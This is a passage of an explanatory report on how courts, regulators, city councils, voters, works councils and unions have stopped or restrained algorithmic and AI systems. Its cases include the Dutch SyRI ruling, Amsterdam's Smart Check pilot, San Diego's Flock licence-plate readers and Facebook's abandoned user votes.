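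The court declared that the legal provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect on the organisations that had sued or the people they represented. One of those organisations, Privacy First, represented everyone in the Netherlands. The court did not directly order anyone to switch off the software, but without those provisions the government had no lawful basis for SyRI and stopped using it. Since the court found nothing wrong with risk profiles as such, parliament could still pass a new law with better safeguards.

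The court also decided who could bring a claim. The National Client Participation Council represents people who receive benefits and other services, and by law it consults with the minister on work and income policy. The court refused to hear its claim because it was a consultative body without legal personality, unlike a Dutch works council, which a company's employees elect and which can go to court over certain matters. Two writers also lost their claims because they could not show that SyRI was likely to have processed their data. The body closest to the affected public therefore had a right to be consulted but could not enforce anything, and the case succeeded because privacy organisations could bring it.

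The court refused the coalition's request that the government disclose the risk models from two SyRI projects, so a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged in 2016 still did not know why. It refused because claimants could use a separate procedure to seek disclosure. The court also refused to order the government to destroy all the data it had collected.

### Complaints and corrective powers under the EU AI Act

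A regulator can act without waiting for someone to sue. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, gives regulators in every member state similar powers.

Anyone can complain to their national market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. Complainants do not need any particular interest in the case, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so the two Dutch writers could complain even though they could not sue. But Article 85 gives complainants no right to an investigation or a decision. It says only that complaints "shall be taken into account" and handled under the authority's own procedures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*.

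The authority itself must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the responsible company or agency to correct it, withdraw it from the market, or recall it from those already using it, by a deadline the authority sets of no more than 15 working days. If the response is inadequate, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country. That measure counts as justified across the EU unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months. *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that follow all the rules but are still dangerous.

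In the invented city, a claimant could therefore report the fraud score to the authority, which could force the office to fix it or stop using it. The complaint puts pressure on the authority, but the claimant cannot make it act if it has too few staff or other priorities.

For now, the authority would also have few rules to enforce. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, which contain the rules for classifying systems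 as high-risk and the duties that follow. An authority can already act against practices the Act prohibits, but someone harmed by an ordinary benefits algorithm before December 2027 will have to rely mostly on older laws, such as the GDPR and the human rights law that ended SyRI.

Some governments have also been slow to set up the regulators. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their central contact point was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

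The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including AI built into the largest online platforms and systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Members of the public can complain about these systems through an online form but must give their names. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints that a company has breached its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that those complaints go through a separate channel, which is open only to businesses that build products on someone else's model.

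The Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had taken a milder first formal step on 24 August, when the AI Office sent model providers requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

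### US federal rules on when agencies must stop

A government can also order its own agencies to stop using a system that falls short of a standard. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to adopt a list of minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety by 1 December 2024, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025.

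The 2025 memo kept the basic rule. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use, assessing and monitoring its effects, and giving people access to human review or an appeal where appropriate. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements.

But the new memo dropped several safeguards that involved the people affected. Agencies no longer have to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision against them, or let them choose a human decision instead where practicable. The older memo also required agencies to consult affected communities and to check for and reduce unlawful discrimination. The new one calls for feedback from "end users and the public". An end user may be the official who reads a score, so an agency could collect feedback without hearing from anyone the score had harmed.

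Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum practices in particular cases, and neither gives an affected person a way to trigger the duty to stop. The agency judges its own compliance. The duty can still end a bad system faster than a lawsuit if officials apply it honestly. But a later administration can remove it with another memo, as happened with the notice and opt-out rules within 13 months.

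### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carefully tested a welfare algorithm and stopped the project when it fell short of the city's own standard, although no outside body could force the city to stop. The city wanted software to help decide which applications for social assistance its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken investigation can be frightening even if the person gets the benefit. The model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to give each application a risk score and sent those above 0.56 for investigation.

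At the end of 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the Participatieraad, a council that advised the city on welfare and was made up of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It also thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications, and it objected to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

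The city treated this as advice on improving the model. Developers removed variables that might discriminate and took more care over personal data, but they continued developing the model. They had tested an early version on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. In that test, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The developers then gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared.

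In 2023 the city used the revised model on real applications for several months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. The city instead reported better performance, fewer false alarms and an inconclusive test for bias. Lighthouse Reports used figures the city had calculated, and it published its code and data, which makes its analysis easier to check.

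In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the city had asked to follow the project, recommended ending it because the benefits did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month, the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped development because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

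According to the city's research site, citizen participation played a crucial role, and the Participatieraad raised the problem of discrimination 20 months before the alderman acted on it. But its advice changed the model without stopping it. The alderman ended the project only after a live test had gone badly, and could have chosen to adjust the model again instead. The pilot also could not settle the Participatieraad's other main objection, that the city should not process this much personal data about people asking for help, because that objection would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model.

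If the Participatieraad had been able to veto Smart Check in March 2022, the pilot would not have put anyone through an unnecessary investigation. However, staff would have kept selecting applications themselves, and the city's tests suggested that they too wrongly investigated women more often than men. The council could not have known whether the model would do better. A power to suspend might have worked better than a veto, because the council could have blocked live use until the city showed that the revised model treated groups equally on recent applications. That condition might not have been enough, since the model had passed a similar test before the pilot and failed only when it was used on new applicants.

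## Local boards, city councils and voters

Amsterdam's Participatieraad could advise the city on its welfare algorithm but could not block it. Santa Clara County in California gave elected officials that power over surveillance technology in 2016, when it passed a local law requiring its departments to get their approval before using it. More than 20 US cities and counties have since passed similar laws. Under these laws, residents and advisory boards comment on a system, then an elected council votes, and the police must follow the council's decision.

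Councillors hold the binding power, but they are part of the city government that operates the system, so residents still have to persuade or replace them. California voters can also decide some of these questions directly. They have stopped a law that relied on algorithms, and San Francisco voters have loosened their city's controls on police technology.

### Why licence-plate readers count as AI

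Many recent disputes concern automated licence-plate readers. A camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate in the picture and stores the number with the time and place. KPBS (2025) reported that San Diego's readers also recorded each car's colour, make and model. Recognising these details in a photograph is a standard use of AI. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reprinted San Diego Union-Tribune article, calls the readers "a powerful AI tool". PANA, which works with refugees and other immigrants, campaigned against the cameras, but the newspaper did the reporting.

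The software alerts officers when a camera records a vehicle linked to a crime, and officers can search the stored records to see where a car has been. A misread plate can lead police to stop an innocent driver. Most drivers it records never receive a decision they could appeal, so the choices that matter most to them are whether the city has the system, how long it keeps the records and who can search them.

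### How a surveillance ordinance works

San Diego's law is called the TRUST (Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology) ordinance. The city's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) sets out the steps as the council amended them that year.

| Step | What happens | Does the result bind the police? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact report | Staff describe the technology's purpose, cost, risks and alternatives, and draft rules for using it | No, but the rules become enforceable if the council adopts them |
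| Community meeting | Staff hold at least one in every council district where they plan to use the technology | No. They must hold the meeting and gather comments, but can reject what people say |
| Advisory board | A Privacy Advisory Board of volunteers can support the plan, suggest changes or object | No. If it takes no action within 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice |
| Council vote | Councillors approve, change or refuse the rules | Yes. Police need this approval to acquire or use new technology |
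| Yearly review | Staff report on the past year, the board advises, and councillors decide whether permission should continue | The board's advice does not, but the council's vote does |

Before approving a technology, councillors must find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that the rules will protect civil rights, and that no effective alternative would be cheaper and less intrusive. They judge this themselves, so a majority that wants a system can usually find that it meets these tests.

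At first, delay by the council restricts the police. They cannot start using a new technology until the council acts, and they must stop using an older one if the council has not authorised it within four meetings of first considering it. Once the council has approved a set of rules, delay lets the police carry on, because the rules stay in force until councillors change them. Permission therefore does not normally lapse, though the council can withdraw it at the yearly review. The council was stricter about the plate readers. Its 2025–26 budget made their continued use depend on approval of the yearly report, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review* (2025).

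Residents also have one binding remedy of their own, a lawsuit. Someone can sue for at least $1,000 if the city watched them in a way that seriously violated the ordinance, though the city can defend itself by fixing the violation within 30 days of a written complaint. Residents can't use this remedy to challenge a system that complies with the ordinance.

San Diego's ordinance has an emergency exception like Oakland's. Staff decide in good faith whether there is a danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage. They must report the use in writing immediately and stop it when the emergency ends.

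### From smart streetlights to plate readers

San Diego passed its ordinance because of an earlier set of cameras. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a way to track traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes. Privacy advocates, civil rights groups and technology experts formed a coalition, now called TRUST SD, to oppose this. By late summer 2020 the whole camera system was off, and in August 2022 the council adopted the ordinance.

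The privacy board faced its first major test the next year, when police asked for 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers. The board advised the city to reject the purchase, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). The council approved the readers anyway, by six votes to three, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). Ubicquia supplied the cameras, and Flock Safety of Atlanta supplied the plate-reading system.

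### How the city loosened its ordinance

The council also weakened the ordinance before it had taken full effect. The original version gave departments one year to submit their existing technology to the board and the council. In August 2023 councillors extended this to four years, so older systems could run without approval until 9 September 2026. The February 2024 amendments, which the mayor proposed as a way to make the law clearer and easier to implement, let departments sign new contracts for those systems in the meantime. The delay did not apply to the plate readers because they were new.

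The exemptions in the 2024 version have no expiry date. They cover city staff working on federal task forces, many databases run by other agencies, and police software that analyses data from surveillance technology that the council has approved or the ordinance exempts. The software exemption could cover some very powerful AI. A plate reader can show that a car was on a certain street, but software that combines plate records with emergency calls and case files could reveal much more about the driver than any one source.

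The police used this exemption in December 2025 to acquire Flock Nova, a platform that combines investigative data from different sources. Axios's *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* reported that the city did not tell the board, the council or the public because it had decided the software did not need review. The board learned about the contract from Axios's reporting in spring 2026. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026), a city attorney told members in April that it was only a trial, not surveillance technology for them to consider.

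Tim Blood, who chaired the board, did not dispute that decision but asked for a say in future ones. Police said they were not using Flock Nova and had no plans to add plate-reader data to it, but the department had decided for itself, with legal advice, that the ordinance did not apply. A board cannot object to a wrong exemption if it does not know about the purchase.

### The board's advice of November 2025

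The plate readers came up for their first yearly review in late 2025. On 5 November the board unanimously recommended that the council "cease the use" of them until police made a series of changes. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) found that neither Flock nor the police department was complying with the ordinance. It set four main conditions:

- Flock had to state in writing that it had followed the city's rules, had shared no data beyond what the police had reported, and had had no data breaches.
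- Someone qualified had to check Flock's security audits regularly. Nobody in the city seemed to be reading them, and the latest did not cover privacy.
- Police had to summarise the public's complaints fully and answer them.
- Police and the city's IT department had to write down which of them was responsible for what.

The board found it hard to weigh the readers' benefits against their costs. For example, police reported that the system had helped in 11 homicide investigations but didn't say how many homicides the city had in a year. The board also noted that San Diego had no professional privacy staff.

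Another version of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), with the same date, recommends approving the readers as long as police make the changes. The board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) record "significant discussion and amendments" before members accepted the final report, so they probably toughened the wording at the meeting. The two versions recommend similar changes but differ on whether the readers should stay on while police make them.

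A week later the council's Public Safety Committee voted 4–0 to reauthorise 54 police technologies, including the licence plate readers (Bremer, 2025, *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police*). The committee required none of the 31 changes the board had identified, according to Times of San Diego.

More than 100 people spoke when the full council met on 9 December, most of them against the readers. Councillors approved continued use by five votes to three, with one abstention. Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted against, said that the city could not promise people their data would be safe from the federal government. Marni von Wilpert and Raul Campillo supported the readers. Von Wilpert pointed out that the city's rules were stricter than state law, and Campillo argued that the policy protected data better than most people's phones did (Times of San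 Diego, 2025).

Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reported police figures of about 600 investigations, more than 400 arrests and $6 million in recovered property, for a system that cost about $2 million a year. Police also said the readers contributed to a drop of more than 20% in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. Vehicle theft fell across the United States that year, so much of the drop might have happened without the readers. The arrest figures are more persuasive, but they do not show how many of those people police would have caught by other means.

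Opponents could point to a setup error that had let other California agencies search San Diego's data. The police chief, Scott Wahl, called it an honest mistake that an audit had caught. Police had also shared data with federal agencies 62 times in 2024, but said none of it was for immigration enforcement.

### How the council came to end the contract

The day after the vote, Council President Joe LaCava and Councillor Kent Lee asked police to look for other vendors. In their memo, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025), they cited a "significant shift at the federal level" since the city had signed the contract. In April 2026 the privacy board again voted unanimously to reject the readers until police fully addressed its recommendations, although it accepted the department's other 53 technologies.

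Opponents then tried to remove the contract from the budget. In June, four of the nine councillors supported the removal, one short of a majority, Voice of San Diego reported. Campillo said the readers had caught people who had killed families in his district, according to KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026). Von Wilpert warned that removing the money would have consequences.

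Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, supplied the fifth vote against them on 13 October. He said that immigration raids had made people afraid to go to work or take their children to school, and that many worried that Flock cameras were helping federal agents. McWhinney (2026) reported the switch the same day in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*. Eight days later, a council committee voted to end the contract, but Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* that Mayor Todd Gloria could still veto the full council's decision. Gloria said that month that limiting the readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals".

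On 12 November, news broke that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having a relationship. The department said its rules allowed this when investigating specific allegations of misconduct, and that it had done so in six cases. Campillo withdrew his support, which gave opponents the six votes needed to override a veto, and von Wilpert also withdrew support. The next day Gloria promised to accept the council's decision. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reprinted KPBS report, quotes him saying Flock and the city's use of it had "clearly lost public trust".

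LaCava moved the yearly review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw permission for the plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to stop authorising the streetlight cameras but kept dozens of other police technologies, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The city began working with Flock to delete all data that police had not already saved as evidence. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut down its mounted plate readers.

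The three councillors who changed sides did so for different reasons. Whitburn acted on residents' fear of the federal government, which opponents had been describing at meetings for a year. Non-citizens cannot vote in San Diego's elections, so for many of the most frightened people, public comment and groups such as TRUST SD were the main ways to influence the council. Campillo and von Wilpert resisted that argument and switched only after the police had used the system, in Campillo's words, "inappropriately to surveil one of their own". Opponents had a majority before that news, but it might not have been large enough to override a veto.

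### Whether the board's advice mattered

The board's advice did not decide any of the main votes. Councillors approved the readers in 2023 and again in 2025 against the board's recommendation, and none of the three who later switched cited the board in their reported explanations. The advice had more effect on how police ran the system. The department agreed to accept or consider most of the changes the board wanted, and Wahl said it had expanded audits, improved public reporting and tightened its rules on sharing data. The board's official finding also supported complaints that officials might otherwise have attributed to activists.

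The council's vote mattered more, but councillors could have ended the contract without the ordinance by cutting its funding, as four of them tried to do in June. The ordinance gave them a public report to question and a fixed date on which they had to take a position. LaCava could bring that date forward when the scandal broke, instead of waiting for the next budget.

If the board's advice had been binding from the start, San Diego would probably never have installed the plate readers. If it had become binding only in November 2025, the cameras would have been shut off a year earlier than they were, but perhaps not for long. The board had asked for a suspension with conditions, and police were already meeting some of them, so the system might have come back with better audits and a written promise from Flock. The four main conditions dealt mostly with the company, outside access to the data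 and the division of work within the city, and none would clearly have prevented police from tracking the officer and the victim.

### What other cities decided in 2026

Other California councils heard similar complaints about Flock in 2026 and reached different decisions. In January, Santa Cruz voted 6–1 to end its contract but did not rule out a replacement, Santa Cruz Local (2026) reported. Outside agencies had searched the city's data on behalf of federal law enforcement. In Mountain View, the cameras were turned off before the council had decided what to do, according to the Mountain View Voice, and the city then terminated its contract.

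San José kept its cameras under tighter limits. KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026) reported that the council voted unanimously in March for changes the police chief had proposed. The plan cut the time police could keep data from one year to 30 days, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*. Some residents at the meeting said the cameras helped an understaffed police force and asked the council to keep them, while others objected to being watched at all. Keeping data for less time reduces how far back anyone can trace a driver's movements, but it doesn't help people who object to being recorded. San Diego already had a 30-day limit when its council voted to end the system.

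In Richmond, the police chief switched off the license plate readers himself in November 2025 after discovering a problem with a national search feature. Richmondside (2026) reported that the council voted 4–3 in March to turn them back on for the rest of 2026. Berkeley extended its Flock camera contract for a year in May but postponed a police request for drones and fixed cameras, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026).

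Councils with the same power can use it to end, restrict or restart a system. Richmond's result would have changed if one councillor had voted the other way. Refusals may be rarer than news coverage suggests, since Flock said almost 350 California cities were still using its products when Mountain View turned its cameras off.

### California's vote on bail algorithms

Voters can overrule elected officials in states that allow referendums. In California, opponents of a new state law can put it on hold by collecting enough signatures, and it then takes effect only if a majority votes for it. In November 2020, Californians used this procedure to reject a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments.

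Under cash bail, people awaiting trial can leave jail if they pay a deposit, which they get back if they attend court. Those who cannot afford it often pay a bail company a non-refundable fee or stay in jail. The legislature voted in 2018 to abolish this system. Officials would instead have assessed most people arrested for serious offences, with the help of software that estimated how likely each person was to miss court or commit another crime. They would have released people rated low risk and kept those rated high risk in jail until a judge could hear the case. Local rules would have determined whether people in between went free.

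The law threatened to put bail companies out of business, and they and their insurers paid for the signature drive and most of the campaign against it. The law's supporters included Governor Gavin Newsom and a large public-sector union. John Arnold, a billionaire whose foundation had developed a widely used risk score, was among their campaign's main donors. The question was on the ballot as Proposition 25, and a "yes" vote would have kept the law. About 56.4% voted no.

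Some civil rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and California's branch of the NAACP, also campaigned for a "no" vote on the law, although they opposed cash bail. Critics argued that risk scores rely on records of past arrests and so carry forward racial bias in policing. Many also thought the law gave judges too much power to detain people before trial. The American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates had opposed the final version of the bill in 2018 for similar reasons.

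The vote was a real veto, because it stopped the state from putting the law into effect. But many California counties already used risk scores alongside cash bail and could continue to do so. The vote also left in place the cash bail system that Human Rights Watch wanted to abolish. Voters who distrusted algorithms, voters who wanted tougher treatment of suspects and bail agents protecting their businesses all had to cast the same vote, so the result does not show how many Californians objected to the software.

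More than 16 million people voted on Proposition 25, and few of them were ever likely to be jailed because they could not pay bail. An industry with a direct financial interest had put the question on the ballot, which illustrates the risk that interested parties will capture a public power. The civil rights groups' opposition makes it harder to attribute the result to the industry's money alone, though without that money there might have been no vote.

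### San Francisco's Proposition E

San Francisco had one of the country's strictest surveillance ordinances. From 2019, police and other city departments needed approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, before acquiring or using new surveillance technology. The ordinance also made San Francisco the first major US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition.

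In March 2024, Mayor London Breed asked voters to loosen these controls through Proposition E. It lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before sending the supervisors a policy for it. Police can keep using the technology after that unless the supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. The measure also makes it easier for police to use drones and public cameras, chase suspects by car and spend less time on paperwork.

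Supporters argued that officers needed modern tools and that the approval process took too long. The local ACLU affiliate and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the measure would let police test unproven technology on residents without telling them. About 54% of voters supported the measure.

Under Proposition E, a new tool stays in use if the supervisors do nothing, whereas before the vote it stayed out of use. Supervisors will have up to a year of evidence when they decide, but most of it will come from the department that wants to keep the tool.

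San Franciscans gave up this control in a fair vote, and they may have been right that crime was a more urgent problem than surveillance. But the 54% who supported the measure also gave up the control for the 46% who opposed it and for residents who could not vote, and the people police were most likely to surveil had no separate say.

When a system needs advance approval, the public finds out about it and can object before the police start using it. In San Francisco, people may now find out up to a year after the police start. A council can still approve a system despite objections, as San Diego's did in 2023 when it accepted the city's plate readers against its board's advice.

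## Binding and advisory powers over companies' AI systems

Unlike residents of San Diego or San Francisco, who can vote out the officials who approve a surveillance system, people affected by a company's AI system cannot vote out the company's managers. Any power they hold over the system comes from the law or from the company itself. If they and the company disagree, the company can withdraw a power it granted, but it must respect one created by law until legislators change the law.

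Employees hold some of the strongest legal powers. Individual drivers and couriers in the EU can ask for a review after an app closes their account, and some countries also let a workforce act through elected representatives before an employer introduces a system.

### German works councils

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them to management. German employees can set one up in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Most workplaces have none, and fewer than half of private-sector employees are covered. Where a council exists, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act lists matters that the council and the employer must decide together, which is known as co-determination. One is the use of technology "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance, in the law firm Luther's translation.

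The Federal Labour Court has long held that this rule covers any device suitable for monitoring employees, according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer*. Scheduling software that logs when each employee finishes a task therefore falls under the rule, even if the employer only wanted to plan shifts. Many AI tools keep similar records, so the court's reading extends the rule well beyond its literal wording, which would cover only tools bought to watch people.

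Suppose a German warehouse wants software that predicts how many parcels each worker should pack and alerts supervisors when someone falls behind. Management needs the works council's agreement to introduce it. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, according to *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for companies from Business Location Center. Each side appoints an equal number of members, and a neutral chair can break a tie. The committee might allow the software but forbid supervisors to see individual scores. The council can therefore stop management from acting alone, but it cannot make the final decision itself.

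Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns employers that a works council can ask a labour court to block the launch of an AI system, or to suspend one already in use, until co-determination is complete. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A council elected after the system was introduced can still claim its rights over it. If the council needs an expert to assess the system, the employer must pay for one, so the council does not have to rely on management's description.

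Employers object that councils can misuse this power. Luther complains that some councils are obstructive and exercise co-determination for its own sake. A council could also hold up useful software to win a concession on something else. The conciliation committee limits such tactics, because a council that refuses every compromise may lose the deciding vote, but the process can still delay a project considerably. Parliament can narrow councils' rights, although companies cannot abolish them. Germany's governing parties want employers to be able to introduce AI more quickly, and Covington expects employers' associations and unions to draw up proposals that could change the law.

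The rights already have a clear limit. A global medical technology manufacturer let employees use ChatGPT at work through private accounts that they paid for themselves, and it posted guidelines on its intranet. Its works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction to prohibit ChatGPT and similar tools and to make the company take the guidelines down, Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report. The court refused on 16 January 2024. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk that the employer would monitor employees, because they used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser.

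Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) reads the ruling as applying only to employers that provide no AI system of their own. If the manufacturer had bought the accounts and could see who used them and how, it would probably have needed the council's agreement. This gives employers an incentive to leave staff on private accounts, even though the company then has less control over the confidential data they type in.

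The case also shows that a council has a strong position when it objects to software because it monitors people, but a weaker one when it objects because the software might replace them. When AI leads to a major reorganisation, the employer must inform and consult the council. The council can force the employer to agree a plan to compensate employees who lose out, but cannot force it to call off the reorganisation.

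### French courts and the duty to consult

French employees elect a social and economic committee (CSE), which the employer must consult before introducing new technology or making major changes to working conditions. The employer can reject the committee's opinion, but courts have shut down AI tools to protect the committee's right to be consulted.

In January 2024 a company told its committee that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The committee repeatedly asked for a consultation, and the company replied that it only had to keep the committee informed. The committee sued in June. The company began a consultation in September, but in November the committee went back to court, arguing that management had deployed the tools without waiting for the committee's opinion.

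The company argued that it was still testing the tools. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, decided that the pilot was the first stage of implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation ended, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes this as the first French ruling on a company's use of AI. France's highest court for employment cases had already confirmed three months earlier that judges may suspend a measure until the employer has consulted the committee, calling this an appropriate way to end the breach (Cour de cassation, 2024).

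The committee could not block the tools permanently. French law normally gives a committee one month to deliver its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and then treats the consultation as complete even if the committee has said nothing. The company could probably have finished consulting the committee by the spring of 2024 and launched the tools over its objections. Because it refused, it was still waiting to launch them 13 months after announcing them. The right to be heard first gave the committee more influence than its advice alone would have, as it did for the Philadelphia residents who could hold up the city's plans.

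CMS's *L'IA suspendue* reports that another court, in Créteil, ordered a similar suspension in July 2025. In what appears to be the same case, the journalists' union SNJ announced that the publisher Infopro Digital had to deactivate all the generative AI tools it had given staff until it completed a consultation, or pay €1,000 a day. Management had argued that generative AI was not a new technology.

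Courts do not always require employers to consult their committees about AI systems. In February 2026 a Paris court ruled that an employer did not have to consult its committee about a voluntary four-month trial of Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* gives the court's reasons. The employer had not decided whether to adopt the assistant permanently, and the trial did not target particular jobs or tasks. The court considered the committee's fears of lost jobs and more intense work hypothetical, and it held that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

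That ruling is difficult for employees because a trial is often the best way to find out whether a tool makes work more intense. They may have to wait for a consultation until the employer has that evidence and has become attached to the tool, although the committee could still demand one if the trial dragged on. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* finds that judges have generally agreed with committees that employers must consult them about AI, but have been more divided on whether committees can appoint an expert.

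### A negotiated power to suspend

Workers can also bargain for powers that the law does not give them. SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen actors and other performers, went on strike against major video game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI that can imitate a performer's voice or movements. In July 2025, members approved a new contract with about 95% of the vote. Under the contract, companies must tell performers how they intend to use their digital replicas and get their consent. If the union strikes again, performers can suspend that consent, which bars the companies from using the replicas to generate new material.

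Without that clause, a company could have kept using an actor's replica while the actor was on strike. The contract is still in force, and its last agreed pay rise is due in November 2027. The companies cannot drop the clause until the contract ends, when the union will have to win it again. The protection also depends on the union's ability to stop production, which most people affected by an AI system lack.

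### Facebook's user votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote on the rules that governed the site, including how it used their data. This power looked far broader than a works council's, though the votes did not concern AI. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos write in *A Democracy called Facebook* that they know of no other attempt on that scale to let users of a social network make policy.

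Facebook introduced user voting to end a dispute over its terms. In February 2009 it changed them so that it could keep using people's information after they had left the site, but it backed down after users and privacy groups protested. Facebook (2009) then announced that users would be able to comment on proposed rules and vote on them, and that a result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Products had to comply with the rules, but the company kept control of their timing and launch, and users could not vote to stop one.

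| Vote | People who voted | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 | About 60 million | About 75% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% against the new rules | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 318 million | 88% against the new rules | Adopted them and ended voting |

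Facebook waived its 30% turnout threshold for a user vote in 2009, when users agreed with the company, but applied it in 2012, when they did not. Only 0.32% of users voted in 2009, but Facebook said it would treat the result as valid (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, 2009). It also said in a blog post that it would consider lowering the threshold for future votes (Associated Press, 2009). It had not done so by June 2012, when users rejected a set of changes. Facebook's announcement described that result as advisory because too few people had taken part (reprinted in Benton Institute, *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

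In November 2012 Facebook proposed, among other changes, to abolish its system of user votes, which it said encouraged people to post many comments instead of good ones. In the last vote under that system, 589,141 of the 668,872 people who voted wanted to keep the existing rules. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, announced for the company the next day that it would adopt the new rules, noting that less than 1% of its billion users had participated.

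Schrage had a point about turnout. Roughly one user in 1,600 voted in December 2012, and those who did probably cared more about privacy than the rest. A company would have good reason not to let such a small, self-selected group bind everyone else. But the threshold was higher than the US population at the time, and Facebook's own rules made it hard to reach. Before a vote, a proposal had to attract 7,000 comments, and only two of the 11 proposals subject to that rule did. One of them, in June 2012, did so after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems built a website to organise the comments. Users then had a week to vote, and could only accept or reject the whole document.

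Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 users' comments from around the final vote. Many users complained that nobody had told them about it, and some had found Facebook's email in a spam folder after voting closed. Schrage wrote that the company had made substantial efforts to inform people by email and in their news feeds. But in 2010 Facebook had taken part in an experiment on 61 million users, which found that showing people that their friends had voted raised turnout in that year's US congressional elections. Engelmann and colleagues point out that Facebook did not use such methods for its own votes.

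Even a much better campaign would have been very unlikely to get 318 million people to vote. A random sample of a few thousand users would have represented the membership better than either of the 2012 votes, with far less effort. But users would still have had no legal way to keep a power that Facebook wanted to take back.

### Meta's Oversight Board

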